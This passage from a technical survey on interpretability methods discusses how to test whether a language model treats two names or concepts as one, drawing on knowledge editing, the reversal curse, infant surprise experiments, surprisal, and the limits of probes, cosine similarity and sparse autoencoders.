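Research on knowledge editing comes closer to the full test, because researchers change a fact under one name and then ask the model about it under another. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, called this "subject aliasing". For example, they edited a model to give the musician Prince a new sibling, then asked it about the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson. Accuracy on these alias questions was at least 86.8% for every combination of model, method and dataset they tried. It was often far lower on questions that required a logical inference from the new fact, and as low as 5.5% in one case.

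However, the tests included only edits that had worked and questions the model had answered correctly before the edit, so the model could already retrieve the old fact under the alias. The high scores show that an edit usually carries over to names the model already connects with the edited subject, but they provide little evidence about aliases it does not know.

Transfer also depends on the editing method. *SUIT* (2025) reports results for 100 edits from the same benchmark, all about well-known subjects. AlphaEdit and the paper's own method both scored 1.000 on aliases, while an older method, MEMIT, scored 0.131. The concepts the model had before the edit cannot explain this difference. On a test of whether other correct answers about the subject survived, MEMIT scored 0.074 and the other two methods scored 1.000. MEMIT's low alias score is therefore more likely to reflect general damage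 than separate concepts.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *UniEdit*, compared editing with fine-tuning and with teaching in the prompt. Their benchmark pairs each new fact with a related question whose answer should follow from it and an unrelated question whose answer should stay the same. The related questions involve aliases, but also paraphrases, reversed relations and multi-step inferences. Dividing the gain on related questions by the gain on the taught facts, both in percentage points, gives a rough transfer ratio. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1 8B, which scored 43.7% on the taught facts and 51.8% on the related questions before any teaching.

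| Method | Taught facts | Related questions | Ratio of gains | Unrelated answers preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the prompt | 93.5% | 89.5% | 0.76 | 80.8% |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 69.0% | 0.31 | 93.5% |
| Editing with AlphaEdit | 84.1% | 55.1% | 0.08 | 98.7% |
| Editing with ROME | 75.8% | 51.4% | −0.01 | 95.1% |

The model started with the same concepts each time, yet the ratio ranged from −0.01 to 0.76. The transfer ratio therefore depends on the teaching method as well as the model. Teaching in the prompt probably does best because the fact is already in the model's input and doesn't have to be retrieved from its weights. But this method also changed more unrelated answers than any other, so some of the transfer may be indiscriminate.

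### Why low transfer is ambiguous

A low ratio may mean that the model has two concepts, or that it has one concept but fails to retrieve what it learned when the question uses b. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) described a failure of this second kind in *The Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about fictitious people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each fact they later tested appeared in 30 wordings, always with the name and the description in the same order. The training data also included other facts in both orders, to help the model learn that such facts can be reversed.

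When the description came first in training, the largest model gave the name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the description from the name only 0.1% of the time. When the name came first, it gave the description from the name 50.0% of the time, but never the name from the description. In this last case, the correct name was no more probable than a random name from the training set, so the model showed no detectable transfer.

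The same kind of model can make the inference when the fact is in its prompt, so its failure after fine-tuning need not mean that it lacks a single concept of the person. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) attributes the failure partly to the training objective. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on reversed text as well as ordinary text, keeping names intact, and the models did much better on reversal tasks.

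To find out why transfer is low, the experimenter can add "Hesperus is Phosphorus" to the prompt and test again. If the model still does not accept the claim about Phosphorus, it is failing to retrieve or apply what it learned about Hesperus, and the low ratio is no evidence of two concepts. If its belief rises to the ceiling, the model may have had two concepts that it had not connected. But the added sentence also contains the name "Hesperus", which may be enough for the model to retrieve what it learned under that name. A control for this mentions Hesperus in the prompt without stating the identity. If that raises belief in the claim about Phosphorus just as much, the original problem was probably retrieval.

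The identity should be stated in the prompt, not taught by fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned on "Hesperus is Phosphorus" might be able to get from Hesperus to Phosphorus but not from Phosphorus to Hesperus, which a question about Phosphorus requires.

Asking the model whether a is b is a poor substitute for telling it that a is b. Nishida and colleagues asked Pythia-12B questions such as "Is NYT an initialism for The New York Times?" It answered correctly for 33.4% of the true pairs and 71.1% of the false ones, an average of 52.2%, which is barely better than guessing. The answers also didn't explain which kinds of alias caused trouble in the factual questions. A model that answers no to such a question may have two concepts, or it may just tend to answer no.

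### Why high transfer is ambiguous

A model could have two concepts, believe that they apply to the same thing, and infer the claim about b from the claim about a, as an astronomer who knows that Hesperus is Phosphorus could. If the model writes out its reasoning, it can even state the identity before it answers. Measuring the probability of an immediate "yes" prevents the model from writing out this step, but it may still make the inference within its activations.

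Invented names can show how much transfer can result from inference alone. The experimenter makes up two names, teaches the model a claim under one, and tells it in only half of the runs that both names refer to the same thing. If the ratio is at the floor without this information and near the ceiling with it, inference is enough to produce high transfer. A high ratio for a familiar pair such as Hesperus and Phosphorus is then no evidence of a single concept. For familiar pairs, the experimenter can also ask the model to suppose that a and b are different things. If its belief in the claim about b then drops while its belief in the claim about a stays high, the model can at least distinguish the two in that context.

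Transfer may also happen without any inference. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, tested five editing methods on the model GPT-J. On average, the edits correctly changed 62.5% of the related facts that should have changed, but also disrupted 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same. An experimenter who checked only the first group might conclude that the model had understood what followed from the edit.

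*Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) suggests that facts stored in similar parameters respond similarly to an edit, even if they are logically unrelated or contradictory. If so, editing a belief about a may change a belief about b because their weights overlap, whether or not the model treats a and b as distinct. The floor, measured with a similar but distinct item, helps to detect this, since an edit that spreads indiscriminately should also change the model's answers about that item.

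Even when a model gives the right answer in both directions, it may have stored the fact twice. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied two training methods that reduce the reversal curse by hiding words for the model to fill in. In masked language modelling, the model sees the words on both sides of each gap. In masked fine-tuning, a model that reads from left to right sees a passage with gaps and then learns to predict the complete passage. On the fictitious celebrities, a BERT model trained with masked language modelling scored 86.4% in the untrained direction, and a Gemma model trained with masked fine-tuning scored 45.0%. Both scores fell to zero when training never hid the person's name, so the models succeeded only if they had practised predicting names.

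Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the activations for each fact with those for its reverse. The two were far apart, and a linear classifier could not reliably tell a fact and its reverse from some pairs of different facts. These included pairs of unrelated facts after masked fine-tuning, but were mainly pairs of facts about the same subject after masked language modelling. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models probably store the two directions of a fact as separate entries. However, some distance is to be expected, since the activations came from just before the models gave two different answers, and a linear classifier could miss a nonlinear connection between the entries.

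## Testing by surprise: which violations does the model register?

Infants cannot say what they believe, so developmental psychologists often measure how long they look at something. Infants tend to look longer at outcomes that surprise them, and an outcome surprises them only if they expected something else. If a ball rolls behind a screen and an infant stares when the experimenter removes the screen and the ball is gone, the infant presumably expected it to still be there. Researchers have adapted this method, known as violation of expectation, to neural networks.

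### One toy or two?

In *Infants' Metaphysics*, Xu and Carey (1996) tested whether infants use differences between objects to work out how many there are. A 10-month-old repeatedly watched a toy duck come out from one side of a screen and go back, then a ball do the same on the other side. The experimenter then removed the screen to show either both toys or only one. Adults infer that there are at least two toys, so seeing only one surprises them.

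Infants generally prefer looking at two different toys to looking at one. Xu and Carey therefore measured this preference separately and checked whether it changed when the infants had evidence of two toys. The table gives average looking times in seconds, with 16 infants in each row. The last two rows show results for the same infants, tested with different toys.

| Age | What the infants saw first | One toy | Two toys |
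|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months | Neither toy | 8.3 | 11.7 |
| 10 months | The toys one at a time | 7.3 | 10.3 |
| 10 months | Both toys together, then one at a time | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| 12 months | Neither toy | 8.1 | 11.5 |
| 12 months | The toys one at a time | 8.7 | 7.7 |

The 10-month-olds who saw the toys only one at a time kept the usual preference for two. Those who had also seen them together lost it, which suggests that they expected two toys and found a single one surprising. The 12-month-olds lost the preference even when they had seen the toys only one at a time.

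The younger infants had noticed that the duck and the ball were different, but apparently did not use the difference to count the toys. Xu and Carey left each toy in view for a while during the procedure and timed how long infants looked at it. Infants who saw the same toy repeatedly soon lost interest, but infants who saw the duck and the ball in turn did not. The younger infants resemble Network C, which stores a distinction that its output does not reflect.

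Wilcox and Baillargeon (1998), in *Object Individuation in Infancy*, offered a different explanation for the failure. The 10-month-olds may have known that there were two toys but found it too hard to compare two separate events, the toys coming and going and the final display. Wilcox and Baillargeon call this comparison event mapping, and distinguish it from event monitoring, in which an infant follows a single event.

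The older infants' success also has simpler explanations. Cacchione, Schaub and Rakoczy (2013) point out that infants might respond to how much two objects differ overall. A round cup and a square cup differ less than a square cup and a round ball, so an infant could appear to distinguish cups from balls without having either concept. *Why Not Just Features?* (Hildebrandt, Lonnemann and Glauer, 2020) likewise considers whether the properties infants see could explain their behaviour in these tasks. Xu and Carey acknowledge that their data do not show whether 12-month-olds rely on kinds, such as ball and bottle, or just on properties such as shape.

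### The cost of a violation, in bits

For a language model, the measure of surprise is the surprisal of a word w, S(w) = −log₂ P(w | the preceding text). To test whether an expectation carries over from a to b, the experimenter states a property of a and then compares two continuations of a later sentence, one that confirms the property and one that contradicts it. The cost of the violation is

V = [S(contradiction) − S(confirmation)] with the context − [S(contradiction) − S(confirmation)] without it.

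The context is the statement about a. The second bracket removes any bias the model already had toward one of the words, for example because that word is more common.

In an invented example, a story says that the dust on Hesperus is red. Later, a ship lands on Hesperus, and the sentence ends "the dust on its wheels was". The model gives "red" a probability of 0.50 and "grey" 0.02, so their surprisals are 1.00 and 5.64 bits, a difference of 4.64 bits. If the ship lands on Phosphorus instead, the probabilities are 0.25 and 0.20, the surprisals are 2.00 and 2.32 bits, and the difference is 0.32 bits. If "red" and "grey" would be equally probable under either name without the first statement, these differences measure the effect of the violation, and only about 7% of the expectation has carried over from Hesperus to Phosphorus.

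If a model is surprised by grey dust on Phosphorus, it is applying information from text about Hesperus, which is some evidence that it has one concept for both. In the infant experiment, by contrast, an infant who is surprised by a single toy probably represented two.

The surprisal difference is also a change in log-odds, because it is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities. Dividing the difference under b by the difference under a therefore gives a version of the transfer ratio. This version is unaffected by any tendency to answer yes, and it works for models that can't answer questions reliably. But language models often repeat words from their context, so "red" may become more probable after the story describes any planet's dust as red. The experimenter can estimate this effect by having the story describe an unrelated planet's dust as red and then measuring the surprisal difference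 for Phosphorus.

### Surprise in video models

The largest violation-of-expectation experiments on neural networks use video. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) tests V-JEPA, a model that learns by predicting its own internal representation of hidden parts of a video, rather than their pixels. The paper measures surprise as the distance between the representation the model predicts for the next frames and the one it computes from the actual frames.

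V-JEPA received pairs of videos, one possible and one physically impossible, and an answer counted as correct if the impossible video caused more surprise. It scored 98%, 66% and 62% on three benchmarks, where guessing would score 50%. Untrained networks, tested as a control, scored close to 50% on most properties but 58.4% on whether objects need support, probably because the videos contained some simple visual cues. A smaller version of V-JEPA scored 98.1% on that property.

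The smaller V-JEPA did significantly better than untrained networks when objects vanished, but not when they changed colour, passed through each other or collided wrongly. This doesn't show that it has separate features for an object's existence and its colour, because it may have no expectation about colour at all.

A more informative comparison uses two violations that both surprise the model. *Two Actions from One State* (2026) compared an object's sudden jump to another place with a change of colour, in two models that predict the effects of actions. On one task, the jump caused 7.5 times as much surprise as the colour change in one model and 1.3 times as much in the other.

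We can't determine from either ratio how many features the model has. The second model may still distinguish the two kinds of change, because the measure reduces each response to a single number, and two quite different errors can be the same size. The ratio of 7.5 is also ambiguous, since a single variable for the amount of change could respond more strongly to a jump than to a new colour.

A model's greater surprise at an impossible event may not be about physics. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) showed V-JEPA 2 a sphere falling towards either a solid platform or an opening. In each setting, the sphere either stopped at the level of the platform, which is possible only when the platform is there, or fell past it, which is possible only through the opening.

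The model's average error was higher in both settings when the sphere stopped. A test that used only the opening would have suggested that the model understood support. Hristov and colleagues set one cut-off for surprise, above which a clip counted as impossible. With this cut-off, balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on possible and impossible clips, was 80.7% over the opening and 27.1% over the platform. In their other experiments, changing the colours throughout a clip could lower the error, and repeating a single frame could raise it.

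Measuring surprise at the exact place of the violation does not always help. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) describes a pair of videos for which three models had more error at that place in the possible video than in the impossible one. It tentatively suggests that the possible video contained motion missing from the impossible one.

Tests on language models can use the crossed design of Hristov and colleagues. The dust on Hesperus would be red in half the stories and grey in the other half, so each word would confirm the expectation as often as it contradicted it. A model that merely assigns "grey" a low probability, regardless of the story, would then show no more surprise on average at contradictions than at confirmations.

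### One scale or two categories

Language models can also separate categories that people's likelihood ratings do not separate. In *Shades of Zero*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) wrote 70 phrases with different endings. "Baking a cake inside" could end with "an oven" (probable), "an airfryer" (improbable), "a freezer" (impossible) or "a sigh" (inconceivable). People consistently sorted the phrases into these four categories, but they rated the likelihood of both impossible and inconceivable events close to zero, with no statistical difference between them.

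Hu and colleagues then calculated the probabilities that five language models from the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families assigned to the phrases. These probabilities clearly separated all four categories, including impossible and inconceivable, while those of a simpler statistical model did not. In another model, OLMo, the difference between impossible and inconceivable emerged earlier in training than the one between improbable and impossible.

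This shows that the models respond differently to the two categories, but a single internal variable could produce that difference. A model might have one scale for how strange an event is, with inconceivable events further along it. Hu and colleagues leave open whether people treat the difference as one of degree or of kind, and their results don't settle the question for models either.

One test would be to put the phrases in a fairy tale. Magic might make baking a cake in a freezer less surprising without making the phrase about the sigh any less so. If surprise changed for one category and not the other, the difference would be harder to explain with a single scale.

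### What else affects surprisal

"A freezer" and "a sigh" also differ as words, not just in what they imply about the cake. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) warns against using surprisal as the only indicator of a linguistic violation, because surprisal also reflects factors such as word frequency, ambiguity and idiom. The test with Hesperus and Phosphorus avoids part of this problem by using the same two continuations with both names, but it does not remove effects of the names themselves, such as the chemical sense of "Phosphorus".

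Tokenisation also complicates the measurement of surprisal. It divides text into the units a model predicts, called tokens, which are often parts of words. The surprisal of a two-token word is the surprisal of the first token plus that of the second given the first. An experimenter who measures only the first token may be measuring a beginning shared by several words.

A model can also split its probability among several wordings with the same meaning. Suppose it gives "red" a probability of 0.50 after a sentence about Hesperus, but gives "red" and "crimson" 0.25 each after one about Phosphorus. The total probability of reddish dust is the same in both cases, yet the surprisal of "red" is one bit higher for Phosphorus. If "grey" has the same probability in both, the measured difference in surprisal between "grey" and "red" is one bit too low for Phosphorus. Adding up the probabilities of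 all the wordings with the same meaning corrects this, as long as the experimenter can list them.

### A measurement, not a theory

In *surprisal is Not a Theory*, Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026) criticise psychologists for treating language-model surprisal as an explanation of how people read. Surprisal theory holds that less predictable words take more effort to process. They object that models can produce similar surprisals through very different computations, so a good fit to human data does not show what the human mind is doing.

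In one study of GPT-2, Pythia and RoBERTa, three models of similar size, the final probabilities from GPT-2 and Pythia had a correlation of 0.92 on a set of sentence completions. Converting the activations at each layer into next-word guesses showed that the models' predictions developed differently. Few of Pythia's top guesses were real words in the early layers, but the share rose quickly. In GPT-2 the share was fairly high almost throughout, and in RoBERTa it fell in the middle layers before recovering. Similar increases in surprisal at a violation are therefore poor evidence that two models have the same features.

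A further objection, from *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026), is that unless the theory specifies which language model to use, a researcher can always find one whose surprisals fit the reading times, whatever they are. This objection is weaker when the model itself is the subject, because we want to measure its own probabilities. But the experimenter still chooses the stories, the continuations and how large a difference counts. These choices should be fixed in advance, because someone who made them after seeing the results could probably find evidence for either answer.

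### What a null result can mean

If a violation under b causes no extra surprise, we first check the extra surprise under a. If that is also close to zero, the model never formed the expectation and we learn nothing about b from the test. If it is large, the result is ambiguous in the same way as a low transfer ratio, and stating in the story that a is b can again help resolve the ambiguity.

The model may also hold information that its surprise does not reflect. Hristov and colleagues trained a linear probe on V-JEPA 2's activations, using a different set of videos from those with the sphere. The probe distinguished possible from impossible events 57.9% of the time, which is only slightly better than chance but shows that the activations held some of the information. Lin and colleagues (2024) describe a similar gap in infants, who may know that a property matters in a certain kind of event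 and still not use it to tell objects apart.

A lack of surprise can fit more than one account of what the subject represents. Xu and Carey could not tell whether the 10-month-olds had no opinion about the number of toys or believed in a single object that was sometimes a duck and sometimes a ball. They could show that their method detected an expectation of two toys when infants had seen both together. For a language model, a ceiling and a floor like those in the belief test serve the same purpose.

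An average that shows no effect can also hide differences between subjects or between items. Across two of Xu and Carey's experiments, 10-month-olds whose parents said they knew at most one of the words for the toys looked at two toys for 10.1 seconds and at one for 6.3. Those who knew two or three of the words looked at each display for 6.0 seconds. In the experiment with the sphere, the impossible event caused more surprise in one setting and less in the other, so averaging the two would have hidden both effects.

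## Comparing directions, probes and dictionary features

The tests of belief and surprise need only a model's inputs and outputs. An experimenter who can also record its activations can test the distinction more directly by finding a direction for flattery and a direction for sincere praise and comparing them. This takes little computation and requires no intervention on the network. But the result depends on how we measure angles, how we train probes and how large a dictionary we learn, none of which is a property of the model.

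### The angle between two directions

The usual measure is cosine similarity. For directions u and w,

cos(u, w) = (u · w) / (|u| |w|).

The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 when they are the same, 0 when they are at right angles (orthogonal), and −1 when they are opposite. This suggests counting two directions as one feature when their cosine is near 1 and as two features when it is near 0.

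The first half of the rule fails because a model can still distinguish two directions separated by a small angle. Directions with a cosine of 0.95 are about 18 degrees apart, and each has a component perpendicular to the other that is 0.31 times its length. Later layers can read that component and amplify it with large weights.

More fundamentally, training does not fix the angles between directions. An invertible matrix can change the vectors without changing the output, as in the two-layer networks that Braun and colleagues studied. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, show this for the last step of a language model. That step combines a vector λ for the text so far with a vector γ for each word, and gives the word a probability proportional to exp(λ · γ). Multiplying every word vector by an invertible matrix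 A, and every text vector by the inverse transpose of A, preserves these probabilities but can change the angles between word vectors. For example, suppose two concepts have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and A adds the second coordinate to the first. The directions become (1, 0) and (1, 1), and their cosine rises from 0 to 0.71.

We therefore have to decide which changes leave a representation the same. The cosine is meaningful if only rotations do, because rotations preserve it, but not if any invertible matrix does. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the claim that networks represent concepts linearly is a family of hypotheses that differ on which changes these are.

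Park and colleagues try to choose a better measure of angle by looking at how concepts vary. They call two concepts causally separable if each can change freely without the other. Language and gender are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" supply all four combinations of English or French with male or female. A change from English to French and a change from English to Russian are not, since a word cannot undergo both. A causal inner product is a way of multiplying vectors that gives zero for every separable pair. Assuming that a random word's value on one concept is uncorrelated with its value on a separable one, Park and colleagues arrive at the formula

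⟨u, w⟩ = uᵀ Σ⁻¹ w,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the word vectors across the vocabulary. The formula gives less weight to directions in which word vectors vary a lot and more weight to those in which they vary little, an adjustment known as whitening. It also solves the problem with A, because Σ changes along with the vectors and the two changes cancel:

(Au)ᵀ (AΣAᵀ)⁻¹ (Aw) = uᵀ Σ⁻¹ w.

However, other inner products also meet the definition. Park and colleagues chose the simplest and say they have no principle that singles it out.

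They tried the formula on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B, estimating each direction from pairs of words such as "king" and "queen". Most concepts were nearly orthogonal. Most of the exceptions were between related concepts, such as different verb endings or different pairs of languages. Capitalisation overlapped with every language pair except French and Spanish, perhaps because those two languages have similar rules for capitals. One concept, the relation between a thing and its part, did not seem to have a single direction.

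### Why almost everything looks orthogonal

A cosine near 0 does not mean that two directions represent different features, because most pairs of directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal. The cosine between two random directions in n dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√n. Gemma-2B's activations have 2,048 dimensions, so the standard deviation is about 0.02.

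*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that whitening makes this worse by pushing the word vectors as far towards orthogonality as the space allows. It imagines a vocabulary of six letters, a to f, whose whitened vectors are all orthogonal and of length 1. Suppose we call a, b and c "bleggs" and d, e and f "rubes", and represent each category by the sum of its members. The direction from rube to blegg is then orthogonal to the direction from b to a:

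(a + b + c − d − e − f) · (a − b) = 1 − 1 = 0.

The categories are meaningless, yet they show the orthogonality one would expect of a real hierarchy.

The same critique reran a published analysis of Gemma-2B with different words. Joy and sadness were nearly orthogonal, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Categories filled with random objects were also nearly orthogonal, and the pattern remained when random numbers replaced the trained word vectors. Near-orthogonality under this measure is therefore not evidence that a model has learned to distinguish two concepts.

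In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used the causal inner product to compare the directions for all 28 language pairs among eight European languages, in three models. Most pairs of directions with no language in common were nearly orthogonal. They acknowledge that high dimension and whitening can produce this result, and concentrate on the exceptions, which tended to follow linguistic similarity. For example, the direction from Italian to Portuguese partly separated French text from Spanish text. Overlap is more informative than orthogonality here, because two unrelated directions rarely overlap much by chance.

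A shuffled baseline can help separate the effects of learning from those of the method. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) compares cosines between concept vectors in Gemma-2B with cosines between shuffled versions of the vectors. If shuffling destroys a pattern, dimension alone cannot explain it. For a single pair of concepts, such as flattery and praise, the experimenter also needs a ceiling, which they can get by estimating the flattery direction twice from separate sets of examples. If those two estimates have a cosine of only 0.6, a cosine of 0.6 between flattery and praise is as high as we could expect even if the two were a single feature.

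### Two probes with perfect scores

Another approach is to train a probe for each concept and measure its accuracy. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) gives a short example of why accuracy is not enough. Let T be 1 if a restaurant reviewer liked the service, and N be 1 if the reviewer liked the food. One probe outputs T, and another outputs T + αN, where α is between 0 and 1 (0.5 in the table).

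| Liked the service (T) | Liked the food (N) | First probe: T | Second probe: T + 0.5N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

Both probes classify the service perfectly with a cut-off of, say, 0.75. Some cut-off works for any α below 1, because good service always scores at least 1 and bad service at most α. But if we change the food in a review from bad to good and leave the service alone, only the second probe's score changes.

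The second probe lacks discriminant validity, a property that the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske introduced in 1959. A measure has discriminant validity if it does not respond to a different concept when its own target is held fixed. Measures of two concepts may still be correlated if the concepts are. Depression and anxiety often occur together, for example, so anxious people will tend to score higher on a good depression test. The test lacks discriminant validity if, among equally depressed people, the anxious ones still score higher.

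Campbell and Fiske's method requires at least two traits and two ways of measuring each. It checks whether different measures of the same trait agree more closely than measures of different traits made by the same method (Coston, 2026, *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*). We could use two kinds of probe, each measuring both flattery and praise. If the flattery and praise scores from one kind of probe agree more closely than the flattery scores from the two kinds, the kind of probe is influencing the scores more than the concept is.

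### How much of the wrong concept a probe picks up

Klein measured the problem in two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. He trained 70 standard probes in each of four settings, using different layers and fitting methods. In the main condition, the target and the other attribute matched in 90% of the training examples. He then edited texts to change only the other attribute, for example by rewriting a review's comments on the food. He kept the edits that two language models judged clean.

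He divided the average change in score by the gap between the average scores of the two target classes. A result of 0 means no overall shift, and a result of 1 means changing the food moves the service score as far as changing the service would. The table gives the range among probes whose accuracy was statistically equivalent to the best probe's.

| Target | Attribute edited | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
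| Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negative product review | Use of the first person | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |
| Negative product review | Use of negation | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |

Replacing neutral words with synonyms had little effect, with a median shift between 0.01 and 0.06. Accuracy poorly predicted which probes were more selective, with a rank correlation with sensitivity to the edited attribute that ranged from −0.61 to 0.38. Testing the response to the target did not identify the selective probes either. All the most accurate service probes responded strongly when Klein edited the service, but their response to the food varied from −0.10 to 0.89.

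The exact figures are uncertain because the two judges often disagreed about which edits were clean, but the evidence that correlations in the training data caused the problem is clearer. When Klein trained the probes on data in which the target and the other attribute were uncorrelated, the overall shift mostly disappeared, although some sensitivity to food remained. In ordinary reviews, use of the first person is unrelated to whether the review is negative. Yet after training on correlated data, the probes became at least as sensitive to it as to negation, which is naturally more common in negative reviews.

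A flattery probe that also responds to praise is poor evidence that the model has merged the two, since the probe may have learned the mixture from its training data. In the restaurant reviews, the service and food directions had cosines between 0.65 and 0.83, but some of this overlap may also have come from how the probes were trained. Klein removed food-related directions before training the service probe, then chose the probe that did best on reviews where the two opinions differed. This reduced the probe's sensitivity to food from 0.69 to 0.34 in Qwen and from 0.41 to 0.11 in Gemma, with little loss of accuracy.

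A positive result is more informative. If one probe responds to service but not food, and another responds to food but not service, the activations must contain separate information about each. We still do not know whether the model uses both.

### Labels that coincide with something else

Sometimes a probe's target coincides with another attribute in every example. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, gave Qwen3-14B 250 problems from each of three benchmarks, one for deduction, one for induction and one for abduction (inference to the best explanation). A linear probe on layer 32 identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. Another probe identified the source benchmark with the same accuracy, which was inevitable because each type of reasoning came from its own benchmark.

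Sahoo and colleagues then used regression to remove the part of the activations predictable from the source, the number of answer options and the response length. The reasoning probe's accuracy fell to about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They conclude that the probe had detected only the format of the tasks.

This conclusion is too strong. Because source and type of reasoning were perfectly matched, removing the average activation for each source also removes the average for each type of reasoning. Accuracy would have fallen to about chance even if the model had a separate feature for deduction. The experiment shows only that the original 100% accuracy was not evidence of such features, not that they are absent. Testing for them would require inputs that separate source from type of reasoning, such as deductive and inductive problems in the same format and on the same subjects.

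Sahoo and colleagues also report evidence that the model reasons in much the same way on all three benchmarks. When they classified its written reasoning by similarity to descriptions of the three reasoning types, the assigned type matched the intended one only 42.5% of the time. Steering from one type towards another was not significantly more effective than steering in random directions.

### Readable signals that do not control behaviour

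Even a probe that detects the right concept may detect information the model doesn't use, as a probe on network C would. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, give an example from economic decisions. Someone whose shares have lost value has a paper loss until they sell, and a realised loss afterwards. People tend to take more risk after a paper loss and less after a realised one. Walsh and Barkett asked whether the small model Gemma 3 4B distinguishes the two and whether the distinction affects its choices.

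One study computed a direction by averaging the difference in activations within 756 matched pairs of prompts, one describing an open outcome and the other a settled one. At layer 18, this direction also separated new prompts, including some written by a different model. But within matched pairs, the size of the difference along the direction was almost uncorrelated with the size of the difference in behaviour (0.072 for the amount the model bet and 0.001 for its preferred level of risk). Steering along the direction at five strengths, one of them negative, did not change the median bet or the median risk level.

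These results do not show that the model makes no use of the distinction. Adding one direction at one layer may be the wrong intervention, and steering had only a small effect when Walsh and Barkett tested a more direct judgement by asking the model to label each situation as "paper" or "realised". Steering towards "realised" increased the share of "realised" labels from 14.0% to 19.8%, and steering the other way reduced it to 12.0%. Even without steering, only 52% of the labels were correct. Walsh and Barkett treat this test as a rough check because some prompts contained the instructions twice. Still, it suggests that the model's labels barely reflected a difference that a simple projection of its activations revealed.

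### One concept with several vectors

The best direction for reading a concept may differ from the best direction for changing behaviour because the network has more than one vector for it. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, describe how this could happen. Suppose a layer adds information about the previous word to the activations for the current word:

new activations = x + Ay,

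where x represents the current word, y represents the previous word, and A is a matrix that keeps the two apart. If v is the direction for toxic language, v now indicates that the current word is toxic and Av that the previous one was. When A is random, v and Av are nearly orthogonal in a large space. A sparse autoencoder trained on such activations would probably find 2m vectors for m concepts. Wattenberg and Viégas call the duplicates echo features.

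A probe trained on sentences that end in a harmless word such as "the" might find only Av. The probe could predict toxic text well, but subtracting Av might do little to prevent such text if the next word depends mostly on v. Wattenberg and Viégas say it is an open question whether real networks behave like this simplified model, though they think the structure of transformers makes it plausible.

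Whether v and Av count as one feature or two depends on how we name the concept. Both stand for "toxic", but "this word is toxic" and "the previous word was toxic" are different concepts, and we can easily write a sentence in which only one applies. We therefore cannot count concepts by counting orthogonal vectors until we know what role each vector plays.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

Sparse autoencoders don't solve the counting problem, because the list of features each one produces depends on the size of its dictionary. A small dictionary might have one entry for compliments, while a larger one has separate entries for compliments about work and compliments about appearance. Researchers call this feature splitting. The split shows that the activations differ between the two kinds of compliment, but the model may still treat them alike.

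Training a dictionary to use few entries can also leave an entry inactive on some inputs where its feature is present, a problem known as feature absorption. Suppose the activations for "stone" are the sum of two directions, one for words that begin with "s" and one for words that begin with "st". A dictionary with an entry for each direction needs both entries to reconstruct the activations. If the "st" entry instead contains the sum of the two directions, it can reconstruct them alone, and training favours this because it uses fewer entries. The "s" entry then stays inactive on "stone", and anyone who looked only at that entry might conclude that the model does not represent the word's first letter.

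In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a dictionary can give a unique and complete list of features that cannot be broken down further. By combining entries from dictionaries of different sizes, they showed that the smaller ones were incomplete. They also trained a second autoencoder on the vectors in a dictionary, and found that entries in large dictionaries were often combinations of entries from a smaller one. Larger dictionaries therefore do not simply get closer to a list of basic features. If one dictionary has a single entry for flattery and praise and another has two, neither count is the correct one. Leask and colleagues suggest choosing a size to suit the task or looking for another method.

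### Comparing sets of inputs

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, propose comparing the inputs to which a concept applies with the inputs that activate a dictionary entry. They treat a concept as a set of inputs, and allow several entries to represent it together, in which case they count only the inputs that activate all of them. They then define three levels of success:

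- **Detection:** the entries are active on every input to which the concept applies. They may be active on others too.
- **Separation:** they are also inactive, singly or together, on the rest of the data, so that at least one entry is off for every input outside the concept.
- **Approximation:** the match holds across the whole space of possible activations, including regions where the data has no examples, up to a chosen margin of error.

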